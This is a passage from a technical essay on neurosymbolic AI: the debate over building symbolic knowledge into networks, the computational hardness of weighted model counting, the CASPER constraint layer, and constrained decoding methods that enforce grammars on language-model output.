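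In 2022, LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning went further, according to Marcus, who quotes them as writing that everyone in deep learning agrees that human-like AI needs symbol manipulation. He calls this a walk-back of decades of history. LeCun and Browning still expected networks to learn this ability. Marcus allowed that it might be learned, but thought that either symbol manipulation itself or something that makes it learnable had to be built in. He also wanted to use as much existing human knowledge as possible, while LeCun preferred systems that rediscover it.

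### Do code tools vindicate the hybrid view?

Chatbots can now write and run programs, and their makers connect them to solvers and proof checkers. Belle and Marcus, in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (AAAI, 2026), see this as evidence for combining symbolic and statistical methods. They also cite two Google DeepMind systems for olympiad mathematics. AlphaGeometry pairs a language model with a symbolic deduction engine, and AlphaProof uses a language model to guide a search for Lean proofs. Belle and Marcus complain that people often don't acknowledge the symbolic parts and so credit language models with reasoning that comes partly from the tools. They conclude that neurosymbolic methods are probably necessary for progress, but not sufficient.

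The other half of their case, that networks alone reason unreliably, is now less convincing. Their evidence comes mostly from 2025 and earlier. In 2022, Marcus could point to a leading model that struggled to multiply four-digit numbers. In the 2026 test by Kelly and colleagues, which allowed no tools, one model got nearly all of the mathematical and algorithmic question families right. The test also partly supports Marcus, because models still sometimes missed a changed detail in a familiar puzzle.

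Another objection is that counting code tools as a vindication of Marcus changes his claim. In 2022, he argued for building symbolic machinery into AI from the start and for using existing knowledge. A chatbot with a code interpreter has neither in its network. It learned from data when to write a program, and the interpreter contains no knowledge about the problem. Someone who agrees with Sutton's bitter lesson could claim the same chatbot as a success, because it combines a general learning method with a general tool.

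Marcus can fairly say, in answer to part of this criticism, that he did not widen his definition of a hybrid to fit OpenAI's code interpreter. His 2022 essay, published the year before the code interpreter was released, already defined a hybrid as any system that uses both symbols and neural networks. It also said that "a learned hybrid is still a hybrid". *The RAIL Principles* also counts systems that combine language models with programs, tests and verifiers as increasingly neurosymbolic.

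Such a broad definition makes the claim almost impossible to refute. Marcus describes virtually every programming language as a complete symbol-manipulating system, so any network that runs software counts as a hybrid. According to Marcus, the deep-learning pioneers of the early 2010s hoped that networks would eliminate symbols entirely. The use of code tools refutes that hope, but it doesn't settle how much knowledge people should write in by hand.

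*Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* (Marcus, early 2026) describes a direct comparison by researchers at Tufts University. Robots had to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving a stack of pieces one at a time without putting a larger piece on a smaller one. A system with a symbolic planner solved the three-piece version 95% of the time, while the best purely neural robot model managed 34%. With four pieces, which neither approach had trained on, the planner system succeeded 78% of the time and the neural models failed completely. The planner system also used almost a hundred times less energy.

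These differences are large, but the puzzle suits a planner well because its rules are few, exact and known in advance. Marcus himself notes that the Tufts system was purpose-built and that he would prefer one that works out what each situation requires.

### Evidence and names

A useful next experiment would add a third system to the Tufts test, a general model that writes its own planner. If it did as well as the purpose-built hybrid, that would be evidence for using symbols but not for writing the knowledge by hand. If it kept writing planners that broke the rules, the case for building knowledge in would be stronger.

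Answering the question more generally would require comparing systems with and without hand-written knowledge at the same cost, and repeating the comparison as models and training data grow. Sutton's view predicts that the advantage of hand-written knowledge will shrink, and Marcus's that much of it will last, especially in situations unlike the training data. The results so far are mixed. The semantic loss stopped helping once all the images had labels, and a newer Claude model proved Fermat's Last Theorem without the special platform its predecessor needed. But in the dungeon game, the model with rules kept its advantage when the games had more enemies or more steps than in training. Nobody repeated that experiment with much larger transformers, so it doesn't show whether scale would close the gap.

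Testing whether symbolic abilities must be built in requires a different experiment. Researchers could train a network with no symbolic parts on small cases of a task, such as multiplying short numbers, and then test it without tools on much larger ones. Reliable success would show that networks can learn the ability from data. Repeated failure at every scale would support Marcus's view, although a later design could still succeed.

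Other parts of the disagreement are about what counts as neurosymbolic AI. Experiments can't settle these, because people who use different definitions can agree on everything a given system will do. Belle and Marcus mention a narrow definition, the neural extension of weighted model counting, which covers DeepProbLog and the semantic loss but not a chatbot that runs Python. They prefer a broader definition, a "broad church". In a footnote, they acknowledge but don't resolve a debate about whether a Python interpreter counts in the same way as a satisfiability solver.

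A user also can't tell from the name whether impossible cases get zero probability. Suppose the department asks a chatbot with a code interpreter to generate artificial enrolments. If the chatbot writes a program that samples from the nine legal combinations, none of the records will break a rule. If its program leaves out the prerequisite for KR, some of them probably will, and the interpreter will still run the program. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning* shows ChatGPT making this type of mistake on a question about a picture, where it wrote and ran the wrong code. Both versions of the enrolment chatbot are hybrids in Marcus's sense.

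## What exact enforcement costs to compute

A program can easily sample from the nine legal enrolments because there are few enough to list. With hundreds of variables, there are too many legal states to list, and giving each one its correct probability requires the weighted model count, which can take impractically long to compute.

### Counting is harder than finding

Counting the states that obey a set of rules can be hard even when a satisfiability solver can easily find one. If every rule in a department requires students to take at least one of two courses, such as "Probability or Logic", then finding a valid state is trivial, because a student who takes every course obeys all the rules. But counting the valid states is #P-complete, as Leslie Valiant proved in 1979. The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") consists of problems of counting solutions, where a program can quickly check any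 proposed solution. A fast method for one #P-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in the class, and most researchers believe that no such method exists.

The weighted count is at least as hard to compute as the plain count, which is the special case with equal weights. Maene, Derkinderen and De Raedt (2024) recall in *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning* that even an estimate that is probably close to the true value is NP-hard to compute, meaning at least as hard as satisfiability.

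Exact calculation in Bayesian networks reduces to the same count. In the enrolment network, 82% of students take Probability. Of these, 14.6% take Logic, and everyone who skips Probability takes Logic. The translation adds one Boolean variable for each row of Logic's table: θ₁, with weight 0.146 for "true", and θ₂, with weight 1. A single sentence connects them:

Logic if and only if (Probability and θ₁) or (no Probability and θ₂).

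Logic gets weight 1 whether it is true or false, because the weights of θ₁ and θ₂ already include its probabilities. To find the share of students who take Logic, a program adds up the weights of the states in which the sentence and Logic are both true. Students who take Probability contribute 0.82 × 0.146 = 0.12 and the others contribute 0.18 × 1 = 0.18, which gives the correct 30%. A weight now enforces the rule "Probability or Logic", because a student can skip both courses only if θ₂ is false, which has weight 0.

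The sentences grow only in proportion to the tables, so the translation takes little computation and any fast counter would also be a fast program for Bayesian networks. According to Maene and colleagues, weighted counters are state of the art for exact calculation in these networks.

### Why some circuits stay small

Compiling the rules into a circuit does the hard computation once, in advance. Each count then takes a single pass through the circuit, so a neural network can use a new count for every image. But a compiler that always produced small circuits quickly would make every #P problem easy, so some rules must produce very large circuits or take very long to compile.

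The order in which the circuit handles the variables can decide which of these happens. Suppose 15 courses each have a lab, and a student must take both or neither. A diagram that branches on each course and then on its lab needs about 45 decision points, because a pair doesn't affect later branches once it has been checked. If the diagram branches on all 15 courses first, it needs a separate branch for each of the 2¹⁵ = 32,768 combinations of labs the student might have to take. In an SDD or a PSDD, a variable tree that puts each course next to its lab has the same effect as branching on each course and then on its lab.

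For rankings, no such pairing exists, because each item's position is unavailable to every other item. A circuit that fills the positions one at a time needs a separate part for each set of items already used. For the nine squares of tic-tac-toe (*n* = 9), there are 512 such sets, and the circuit's branches have *n* × 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 2ⁿ + 1 = 1,793 free probabilities. Choi, Tavabi and Darwiche reported the same figure for their circuit.

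| Items | Possible rankings | Numbers to fit in the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 362,880 | 1,793 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 4,097 |
| 20 | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 9.4 million |
| 30 | 2.7 × 10³² | 15 billion |

The circuit is vastly smaller than a list of rankings, but each new item still more than doubles it.

### The gradient is as hard as the count

A network that learns through the rules needs the gradient of the count, which is how much the chance that the rules hold changes when one of the network's outputs changes. Maene and colleagues prove that this gradient is no easier to compute than the count itself.

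The derivative of the count with respect to one variable is the count with that variable true minus the count with it false, so two counts are enough to compute it. In the independent enrolment model, the rules hold for 82% of students who take AI and 67.9% of those who don't, so the derivative for AI is 0.141. A derivative can also be used to compute the count. If we add an unrelated variable *t* to the rules and require it to be true, the derivative with respect to *t* is the original count. Computing the gradient exactly is therefore #P-complete, and estimating it with a guarantee is NP-hard, as with the count.

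The obvious estimate comes from drawing states from the network's own probabilities and checking which obey the rules. Like filtering, this fails when valid states are rare, because the number of draws needed grows with one divided by the count. Sampling gets easier as training makes the network more confident. When Maene and colleagues trained a network to add pairs of four-digit numbers written as images, the sampled gradient closely matched the exact one after about 700 training steps.

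Larger problems may never reach that point. Suppose only one state satisfies the rules and the network gives the correct value a probability above one half for 90% of the variables. Each remaining variable contributes a factor of at most one half to the valid state's probability. That probability can be as high as 1 in 1,024 with 100 variables, but is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰ with 1,000. Labelling variables directly helps only if the labels cover nearly all of them.

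### Estimating the gradient from valid states

Maene and colleagues propose an estimator called WeightME, which samples only states that obey the rules, in proportion to their weights. For each variable *x*, it estimates the derivative of the logarithm of the count as

(share of samples with *x* true) ÷ *w* − (share with *x* false) ÷ (1 − *w*),

where *w* is the network's probability for *x*. Among valid enrolments, 71% include AI, while the network's probability is 67%. The estimate should therefore come out near 0.71 ÷ 0.67 − 0.29 ÷ 0.33, or 0.18, which matches the exact value of 0.141 ÷ 0.773. The semantic loss is minus this logarithm up to a constant, so these samples are enough to train with it.

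The number of samples needed for a given accuracy depends on how far the rules shift the probability of *x*, not on the number of variables. By the bound in the proof, an estimate within 10% of the true value, with 95% confidence, takes about 7,500 samples when *x* is Probability, whose probability the rules raise from 82% to 98%. It takes about 113,000 when *x* is AI, whose probability they raise by only four percentage points.

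The samples still have to be generated, and exact sampling is as hard as exact counting. A sampler with a guaranteed error bound can generate them using a number of satisfiability-solver calls that grows only logarithmically with the number of variables, though a single call can be slow. Maene and colleagues used a faster sampler, CMSGen, in their experiments. Statistical tests did not distinguish its samples from the correct distribution, but it has no proven error bound, so the formal guarantee does not cover their results.

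One study compared estimated and exact gradients on 274 problems from model counting competitions and 100 problems built from traffic rules for self-driving cars. A score of 1 means the estimate points in the same direction as the exact gradient, and 0 means it is unrelated.

| Method | 2021 competition | 2022 competition | 2023 competition | Traffic rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeightME, 100 samples | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
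| Fuzzy logic (product version) | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| 100 best partial solutions | timed out | timed out | timed out | 0.69 |
| Sampling from the network, 10,000 draws | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The approximate gradients could be compared with exact ones only on problems that an exact solver can handle. On these problems, none of the solvers used for the approximations was quite as fast as d4, the exact compiler. The test therefore gives no reason to approximate when compilation works, and it can't check the estimates on problems where compilation fails.

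A second experiment tested whether the fast approximations are good enough to learn from. On 33 easier problems with fewer than 1,000 variables, each method had up to 10,000 steps to raise the probability that the rules hold. None succeeded consistently, even when 90% of the variables started with correct values. The comparison excluded WeightME because it finds valid states explicitly and would solve the task trivially.

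### Approximate counts and partial proofs

Hash-based counting, the leading way to approximate the count, has a guarantee on its error. A counter splits the states at random into groups, counts the valid states in one group with a satisfiability solver and multiplies by the number of groups. For the enrolments, it could split the states by whether a student takes exactly one of Logic and AI. Six of the nine valid states are in one group and three are in the other, so the estimate is 12 or 6, depending on which group it counts, and the average is the correct 9. Counters in practice use many such splits and repeat the process to reduce the error.

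Impossible states keep probability zero even with an approximate count, if the program checks each state against the rules and uses the estimate only to rescale the valid ones. The error in the estimate makes the valid states' probabilities all too high or all too low by the same factor, so they don't add up to exactly 1.

Counting errors affect gradients more, because gradients are differences between counts. The derivative for AI is 0.82 − 0.679. If the first count is 10% too low and the second 10% too high, the result is 0.738 − 0.747, which is negative, and training would push AI in the wrong direction. Stopping a compiler early can cause the same error, which is why Dierckx and colleagues average an upper and a lower bound.

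Another shortcut keeps only the *k* most probable proofs, a proof being a set of choices that is enough to satisfy all the rules. The enrolment rules have four minimal ones:

| Proof | Probability |
|---|---|
| Probability and AI | 54.9% |
| Probability and no KR | 54.1% |
| Probability and Logic | 24.6% |
| Logic and no AI | 9.9% |

The proofs overlap, so their probabilities add up to more than 100%. The best two together cover 72.8%, close to the 77.3% covered by all of them, but they leave out three legal combinations that 26 of the 100 students chose: Logic alone, Logic with KR, and Logic with KR and Probability. Training with *k* = 2 would not reward a model for giving probability to these combinations.

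Keeping only a few proofs never adds an impossible state to the count, but systems that do this often use the count only in training. Scallop, a programming language that combines neural networks with logical rules, is an example. When Konathala and colleagues tested it on the 12 × 12 Warcraft maps, keeping the three best proofs, only 66% of its paths were valid, compared with 62.5% for the same network without rules. The trained network chose each cell separately, and nothing forced the cells to form a connected path.

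### Faster hardware

*REASON* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses running time rather than the mathematics. It profiled six systems that combine neural networks with logic or probabilistic circuits, and found that the logical and probabilistic parts took between 35% and 64% of the time. Graphics processors are built for regular work such as multiplying matrices, where they reached 97% of their possible throughput. They reached only 15% on logic operations, because following a circuit's connections means jumping around memory and doing very little arithmetic at each location.

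REASON is a design for a small co-processor that sits beside the graphics processor. A compiler translates rules and circuits into a common graph in which every operation has two inputs, and tree-shaped groups of processing units evaluate it. In simulation, REASON completed whole tasks about 12 times as fast as a workstation graphics card and 50 times as fast as a chip for robots and other small devices, and used 310 to 681 times less energy. The graphics processor figures are measurements on real hardware. REASON occupies 6 square millimetres and draws about 2 watts.

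A constant speed-up helps little against exponential growth. For rankings, whose circuits slightly more than double in size with each added item, running 12 to 50 times faster allows only about three to five more items in the same time. Wan and colleagues observe that these calculations scale poorly because the search space grows exponentially. Their hardware is most useful for circuits that already fit in memory but run too slowly for a robot or an interactive program.

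REASON also shrinks the graphs before running them, which saves about 32% of the memory on average with little change in accuracy. For logical formulas, it removes only redundant parts, without changing their meaning. For probabilistic circuits, it removes the branches that carry the least probability on a dataset. This can give possible states zero probability, but it can't make impossible states possible. In the enrolment PSDD, the least used branch covers students who take AI along with Logic and Probability. Three of the 100 students did this, and all three took all four courses. Removing the branch would give that legal combination zero probability.

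### CASPER and the top answer

Konathala and colleagues' CASPER layer avoids the count by guaranteeing only that choosing each variable's most probable value gives a valid state.

For a single variable, CASPER picks, from the distributions that give a permitted value the highest probability, the one closest to the network's output. In the example of the shape that must be yellow, only red has a higher probability than yellow (0.5 against 0.3), so the layer pools these two probabilities and splits them almost equally. With a margin of 0.01, yellow gets (0.3 + 0.5 + 0.01) ÷ 2 = 0.405 and red gets 0.395, while blue keeps its 0.2.

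The two impossible colours therefore still have a combined probability of 0.595, whereas conditioning would have given them zero. A program that used CASPER's probabilities to calculate a risk would give most of the weight to impossible cases.

If several values are permitted, the layer always selects the one to which the network gave the highest probability, so the reported answer is the same as removing the forbidden values and taking the most probable of the rest. The projection matters for training because it passes a gradient back to the network. However, yellow's output depends only on the sum of the original yellow and red probabilities, so the gradient doesn't favour either one. Konathala and colleagues add a penalty on the distance between the output before and after the correction, which pushes the network towards yellow.

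### One variable at a time

With several variables, CASPER fixes them in an order the user chooses, and each choice limits the later ones. If every big shape is a circle and every yellow shape is a square, for example, choosing "big" and then "yellow" would leave no possible shape. To prevent this, the compiler works backwards from the last variable before processing any images. It finds rules that require conflicting shapes and derives a rule about the earlier variables, in this case that nothing is both big and yellow. Every choice the layer then allows can be completed.

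The order in which the layer chooses attributes affects the answer. Suppose the network gives "big" 0.8, the colours yellow, red and blue 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the shapes circle, square and triangle 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If size comes first, the layer chooses a big red circle, which has probability 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 14.4% under the network. If colour comes first, it chooses yellow, and the rules then force a small square. The small yellow square has probability 3%. Both answers obey the rules, but the first is the most probable valid state, and an exact method would find it in either order.

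The backward step can still take exponential time. Two variables are linked if they appear in a rule together, and processing a variable also links all its earlier neighbours to each other. The conflict width *w* is the largest number of earlier neighbours that any variable ends up with. Compiling time can grow as (*r* + *n*) × *k*^(*w* + 1), where *r* is the number of rules, *n* the number of variables and *k* the largest number of values a variable can take. An exponential worst case is expected because the compiler also determines whether the rules can be satisfied, which is an NP-complete problem.

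### What CASPER achieved

The hardest test used the Warcraft maps, with 10,000 for training and 1,000 for testing at each size. Every method used the same type of network to predict the path directly from the picture. Konathala and colleagues stopped any method that needed more than five seconds per training example.

| Method | 12 × 12: cheapest path | 12 × 12: valid | 30 × 30: cheapest path | 30 × 30: valid |
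|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network without rules | 59.7% | 62.5% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| CCN+ (exact) | 74.2% | 100% | timed out | timed out |
| Semantic probabilistic layer (exact) | timed out | timed out | timed out | timed out |
| CTSketch (approximate) | 60.4% | 62.8% | 5.1% | 6.1% |
| CASPER | 78.7% | 100% | 12.1% | 100% |

On the large maps, CASPER was the only method whose paths were always valid. The approximate methods that finished produced valid paths less than 7% of the time. But only 12% of CASPER's paths had the lowest cost, and only 40.5% came within 10% of it. The main weakness seems to be how the network interprets the terrain. In a variant that predicts the path step by step, an exact search over the network's probabilities, limited to moves down and right, found the lowest-cost path only 6.3% of the time. Methods that leave the planning to a shortest-path algorithm find it more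 than 93% of the time on maps of this size.

Adding CASPER to a trained network, without retraining, gave 78.3% on the small maps. Training with CASPER and then removing it gave 57.8%, no better than a network trained without the rules. Nearly all the benefit therefore comes from enforcing the rules on the network's output.

The time-outs depend partly on how the rules are written. Ahmed and colleagues ran their semantic probabilistic layer on 12 × 12 Warcraft maps in 2022, and 78.2% of its paths matched the correct one exactly, compared with 73.9% for CASPER. Exact conditioning is therefore feasible at this size with a suitable encoding, but the two experiments differ, so the higher score doesn't show that the older layer is better.

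The second test was adding handwritten digits. The network predicts both the digits and their total, and CASPER makes the two agree. The exact methods timed out on sums of more than two digits, while CASPER handled up to 1,024.

| Digits in the sum | 2 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct totals with CASPER | 95.9% | 84.5% | 52.9% | 11.8% | 2.4% |
| Correct totals with CTSketch | 95.0% | 82.4% | 51.7% | 8.4% | 2.3% |

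Reading digits with 99% accuracy is not enough for long sums, because one misread digit usually makes the total wrong. The layer guarantees that the predicted digits match the predicted total at any length, but CTSketch gets the same guarantee by reading the digits and adding them up.

The third test used 10,000 Sudoku boards with handwritten digits. One network read the digits, a second filled in the board, and the rules then corrected it. After this correction, 66% of the test boards were completely right with CASPER and 25% with CTSketch. The full system then blanked out doubtful cells and used a logic program to fill them in, which raised CASPER to 84.7% and CTSketch to 81.0%.

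### The work behind the encodings

Konathala and colleagues say CASPER needs no problem-specific engineering beyond writing the rules, but their tests depended on choosing carefully how to write them. Rules that link neighbouring cells on a map have a conflict width that grows with the side of the map, so large maps become impractical. They instead used one variable for each step of a walk, with the cell occupied at that step as its value. Each step then restricts only the next one, so the width is 1 for any map.

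This encoding also accepts walks that visit a cell twice, so a separate program erases the loops afterwards. It was also slow until cells that the walker could not occupy at a given step were removed. These include cells that the walker has not had time to reach and cells too far from the destination to get there in the remaining steps. Every move also changes the colour of the square, as on a chessboard, so after an even number of moves half the map is out of reach. The table shows the resources needed to compile the rules for the 30 × 30 maps.

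| Version of the rules | Rules after encoding | Compiling time | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every cell allowed at every step | 808,200 | 32.1 hours | 2.8 GB |
| Unreachable cells removed | 379,315 | 16 minutes | 612 MB |
| Also at most 80 steps | 10,806 | 9 seconds | 8.1 MB |

Removing unreachable cells excludes no valid walks, but the 80-step limit does, because it is the length of the longest minimum-cost path in the dataset. A new map whose minimum-cost path takes 90 steps would get a valid path with a higher cost.

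The CASPER paper found no encoding that makes the rules for a whole Sudoku board tractable to compile, since each cell shares a row, column or box with 20 others. The layer therefore applies the no-duplicates rule separately to each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes. Correcting a row can leave a duplicate in a column, so in this test CASPER's guarantee covers each group separately but not the finished board.

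## Enforcing rules on text from language models

Language models, like CASPER, build their output one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and even a small vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens. At each step, the model gives every token a probability based on the text so far, and a program draws one token and adds it to the text. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it.

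### Masking the next token

Suppose the department wants each enrolment recorded in JSON, a common data format that lists names and values inside braces. If the model opens with "Sure, here is the record", the program that reads the records will fail. Token masking prevents this. Before the model draws each token, a checker finds the tokens that could still lead to a valid record, sets the probability of all others to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. At the first step, only tokens that begin with an opening brace keep a nonzero probability. The model can end the text only when the record is complete. For code, the checker follows the grammar of the programming language instead.

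*Attention Meets Reachability* (Alpay and Senturk, 2026) proves that every text completed under such a mask obeys the grammar. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) points out that this does not guarantee that the text will end or that its content is correct.

Masking can still produce invalid text when there is a length limit. According to *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026), common masking programs such as Outlines and XGrammar allow a token if valid text of any length could follow, so a model can keep opening braces until it runs out of room. When a model had to write function calls in JSON within 128 tokens, about 5% of the masked outputs were invalid. Dang and colleagues then used a mask that allows a token only if a valid text can still fit in the remaining space. This made all outputs valid, and generation took 10% longer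 than with no mask, compared with 8% longer for ordinary masking.

### Why masking is not conditioning

Suppose the first token of a text can be *a* or *b*. The model gives *a* a probability of 0.9, but only 1% of the texts it would write after *a* are valid. It gives *b* a probability of 0.1, and 90% of the texts it would write after *b* are valid.

| First token | Model's probability | Chance of a valid finish | After masking | After conditioning |
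|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 90% | 1% | 90% | 9.1% |
| *b* | 10% | 90% | 10% | 90.9% |

Suppose a model gives token *a* a probability of 0.9 and token *b* a probability of 0.1, and valid texts make up 1% of the probability after *a* and 90% after *b*. The mask allows both tokens because a valid text can follow either one. If the program draws *a*, later masks force the text into the valid 1%. Conditioning instead removes the invalid texts and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Valid texts that begin with *a* have a total probability of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and those that begin with *b* have 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the probability of *a* falls to 0.009 ÷ 0.099, or about 9%.

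The exact rule for each step is

*P*(token | text so far, valid finish) = *P*(token | text so far) × *h*(text so far + token) ÷ *h*(text so far)

where *h* is the chance that the unmasked model finishes the text validly. For *a*, this is 0.9 × 0.01 ÷ 0.099 = 0.091. Mathematicians call this correction a Doob *h*-transform. A forbidden token has *h* = 0, so the formula also gives it probability zero. Masking keeps those zeros but ignores the differences in *h* between the allowed tokens.

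Alpay and Senturk prove that masking and conditioning agree at a given step only when *h* is the same for every allowed token. They also prove that the share of probability in the wrong place is at most √(½ ln *r*), where *r* is the ratio of the largest *h* to the smallest. This bound is loose and exceeds 100% once *r* passes about 7.4, so it gives no information about the example, where *r* is 90 and the actual share is about 81%.

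The error is smaller with milder rules. If a program draws courses from the independent enrolment model in the order Logic, KR, Probability, AI and masks each choice, about 10% of the probability ends up on the wrong combinations. The largest error is for KR, Probability and AI without Logic, which gets 23.8% instead of 16.9%. A student who takes KR without Logic must take both Probability and AI, and masking doesn't lower the combination's probability to reflect how unlikely those two choices were.

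### How a hidden Markov model supplies the missing chances

Computing *h* exactly means adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵ continuations of just ten tokens. A PSDD avoids listing its states because many of them share parts of the circuit. In a large language model, each token's probabilities depend on the entire earlier text, so continuations don't share parts in this way.

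A hidden Markov model is a much simpler text generator, and its chance of finishing a partial text validly can be computed. At each step it is in one of a fixed number of hidden states, and that state alone determines the probabilities of the next token and the next state. In 2023, Honghua Zhang and colleagues introduced GeLaTo, which trains a hidden Markov model to imitate the language model's texts and uses its chance of a valid finish in place of *h*, the language model's unknown chance.

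The rule also has to take the form of a finite automaton, which is a set of rule states with instructions for moving between them as tokens arrive. For the rule "the text must contain the word *snow*", two rule states are enough if *snow* is a single token: "not yet" and "done". With *k* tokens left, hidden state *i* and rule state *s*, the imitator's chance of a valid finish is

*h*ₖ(*i*, *s*) = Σ *P*(*v* | *i*) × *P*(*j* | *i*) × *h*ₖ₋₁(*j*, *s*′)

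The sum runs over all tokens *v* and next hidden states *j*, and *s*′ is the rule state after *v*. With no tokens left, the chance is 1 if the rule holds and 0 otherwise. A program computes a table of these chances backwards from the end of the text, then looks them up as it generates.

In the simplest case, the imitator has one hidden state and produces *snow* with probability 1% at every step. With 32 tokens left, the chance that *snow* appears is 1 − 0.99³² = 27.5%. The formula therefore raises the probability of *snow* at the first step from 1% to 0.01 ÷ 0.275 = 3.6%. If the word has not appeared by the last step, its probability becomes 100%. A mask would do nothing for 31 steps and then force *snow* into whatever sentence the model had written. Because the automaton supplies the zeros, a poor imitator makes the probabilities of valid texts less accurate, but invalid texts still get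 zero probability.

GeLaTo handled only keywords. Its 2024 successor, Ctrl-G, accepted any rule written as a deterministic automaton, which is in exactly one state at a time. Dang and colleagues extended the method, under the name probabilistic globally constrained decoding, to automata that can be in several states at once. These are sometimes far smaller. Their automaton for SQL, the standard language for database queries, has 7,999 states, while the equivalent deterministic one has 57,263.

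The method blends the imitator's probabilities with the language model's and corrects the remaining error by generating several texts in parallel. Each text's weight reflects how its probability under the method compares with its correct probability, and the program repeatedly replaces low-weight texts with copies of high-weight ones. With enough texts, this converges to the conditioned distribution, but the method needs many more texts if the starting point is poor. In the two-token example, there is a 66% chance that four masked texts would all begin with *a*, which leaves no text beginning with *b* to copy.

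In one test, Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, had to translate 500 questions into SQL. The table shows how often its queries returned the right result.

| Texts in parallel | Ordinary masking | Masking within the length limit | With hidden Markov model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.8% | 59.0% | 56.2% |
| 4 | 65.4% | 66.8% | 67.9% |
| 8 | 67.2% | 69.0% | 69.1% |

The hidden Markov model improved results by about a point with four texts and hardly at all with eight. In speed tests on the function calls, it made generation 3 to 10 times slower than with an unmasked model, depending on the number of hidden states. With 16 texts, the largest hidden Markov model gave 71.6% correct answers on those calls, compared with 69.7% for ordinary masking. Much of the benefit in these tests came from respecting the length limit and generating several texts, both of which take less programming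 effort than training a hidden Markov model.

### Learning the correction from the checker

Another way to estimate *h* uses information that the masking program already has. The grammar checker records what the text has completed and what can come next, for example that a bracket is open and an operator must follow. In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) drew 1,000 unmasked texts for each grammar and recorded whether each one was valid. They then trained a logistic regression, a small statistical model, to predict validity from the checker's state and the candidate token. During generation, the program multiplies each allowed token's probability by this prediction.

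One experiment compared masking with a corrected version of it on 14 grammars for formulas about binary numbers. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the conditioned distribution, which is zero for a perfect match, averaged 0.16 for masking and 0.04 for the corrected version, which did better on 12 of the 14 grammars. The corrected version took 2.5 seconds per text and masking took 3.0, probably because the correction avoided long detours that the mask would have forced. On four SQL queries, the correction helped with three but made the fourth worse, the only one that joined two tables. The training texts have to include valid ones, so the method would work poorly for rules that an unmasked model almost never satisfies.

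### Going back after a bad start

Yongmin Li and colleagues give a real example of the two-token problem in *AdapTrack* (2025). A programmer using version 2.0 of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, wants to compute the rank of a matrix. The function was once called *matrix_rank* but is now *linalg.matrix_rank*. A model gives the old name a probability of 57.4%, the new name 19.2%, and *matrix_power*, which does something else, 0.2%.

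With masking, *matrix_power* becomes the most likely answer, at 57.7%. The model usually starts with the token "matrix", which the checker allows because other function names begin with it. After "matrix", the checker forbids "rank", so nearly all of the remaining probability goes to "power".

AdapTrack lets the program go back and replace earlier tokens. After finding that "rank" is forbidden, it recalculates how likely the model should have been to start with "matrix" and gets 0.55% instead of 60.46%. It then keeps "matrix" with probability 0.55 ÷ 60.46, or about 0.9%, and otherwise deletes it and draws a different token. This is rejection sampling applied to part of the text, and it doesn't require an estimate of *h* in advance. Li and colleagues prove that this gives the texts explored so far the correct relative probabilities, but the proof doesn't cover texts the program hasn't reached.

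The tests use functions from another library, TensorFlow, whose names gained a longer prefix in a new version. The synthetic test has 419 of these functions, and the second test uses 1,000 snippets of real code from GitHub. The table shows how often the top answer was exactly right for the new version.

| Model | Synthetic: masking | Synthetic: AdapTrack | Real code: masking | Real code: AdapTrack |
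|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 18.4% | 54.9% | 35.6% | 49.3% |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 11.0% | 50.6% | 31.1% | 41.9% |
| StarCoder2 7B | 10.3% | 45.4% | 29.8% | 41.4% |
| CodeLlama Python 7B | 21.2% | 60.9% | 34.4% | 46.8% |

Both tests concern renamed functions, where this problem is most likely to occur. On general programming exercises, with a type checker, AdapTrack improved on masking by 0.6 to 5 percentage points. On one of the two sets of exercises, two of the models did better with no constraint, and Li and colleagues attribute this to limitations of the checker. For the renamed functions, AdapTrack ran the language model about 60% more often than masking did.

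### Writing a draft first

Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, try to reduce the distortion before it occurs. They look at the feasible mass, the total probability that the model gives to the allowed tokens at each step. If a model would probably begin with "Ok" and gives the opening brace only 1%, the mask multiplies the brace's probability by 100. The model then has to continue from text that it would rarely have written.

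One method lets the model write a free draft with its reasoning, then generates the masked answer with the draft in its context. The draft makes the required format and the correct content more likely, so the mask changes the model's probabilities less, but it still allows the same texts.

They tested six open models on 500 competition mathematics problems. The table shows the share of correct answers.

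| Model size (parameters) | Plain prompt | Format described in the prompt | Format described, plus masking | Draft, then masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 24.6% | 20.6% | 6.0% | 19.8% |
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 41.4% | 15.0% | 38.2% |
| 3 billion | 54.2% | 50.3% | 33.4% | 46.8% |
| 7 billion | 71.4% | 71.2% | 43.6% | 52.8% |
| 8 billion | 39.2% | 38.0% | 28.6% | 35.0% |
| 14 billion | 76.0% | 70.8% | 47.6% | 58.6% |

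Describing the format lowered scores by at most about 5 points, and masking lowered them by another 9 to 28. The draft recovered some of that loss for every model. But the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters still scored 17 to 19 points lower than with the plain prompt, although copying a finished answer into a field should reduce scores only a little.

### The case for plain masking

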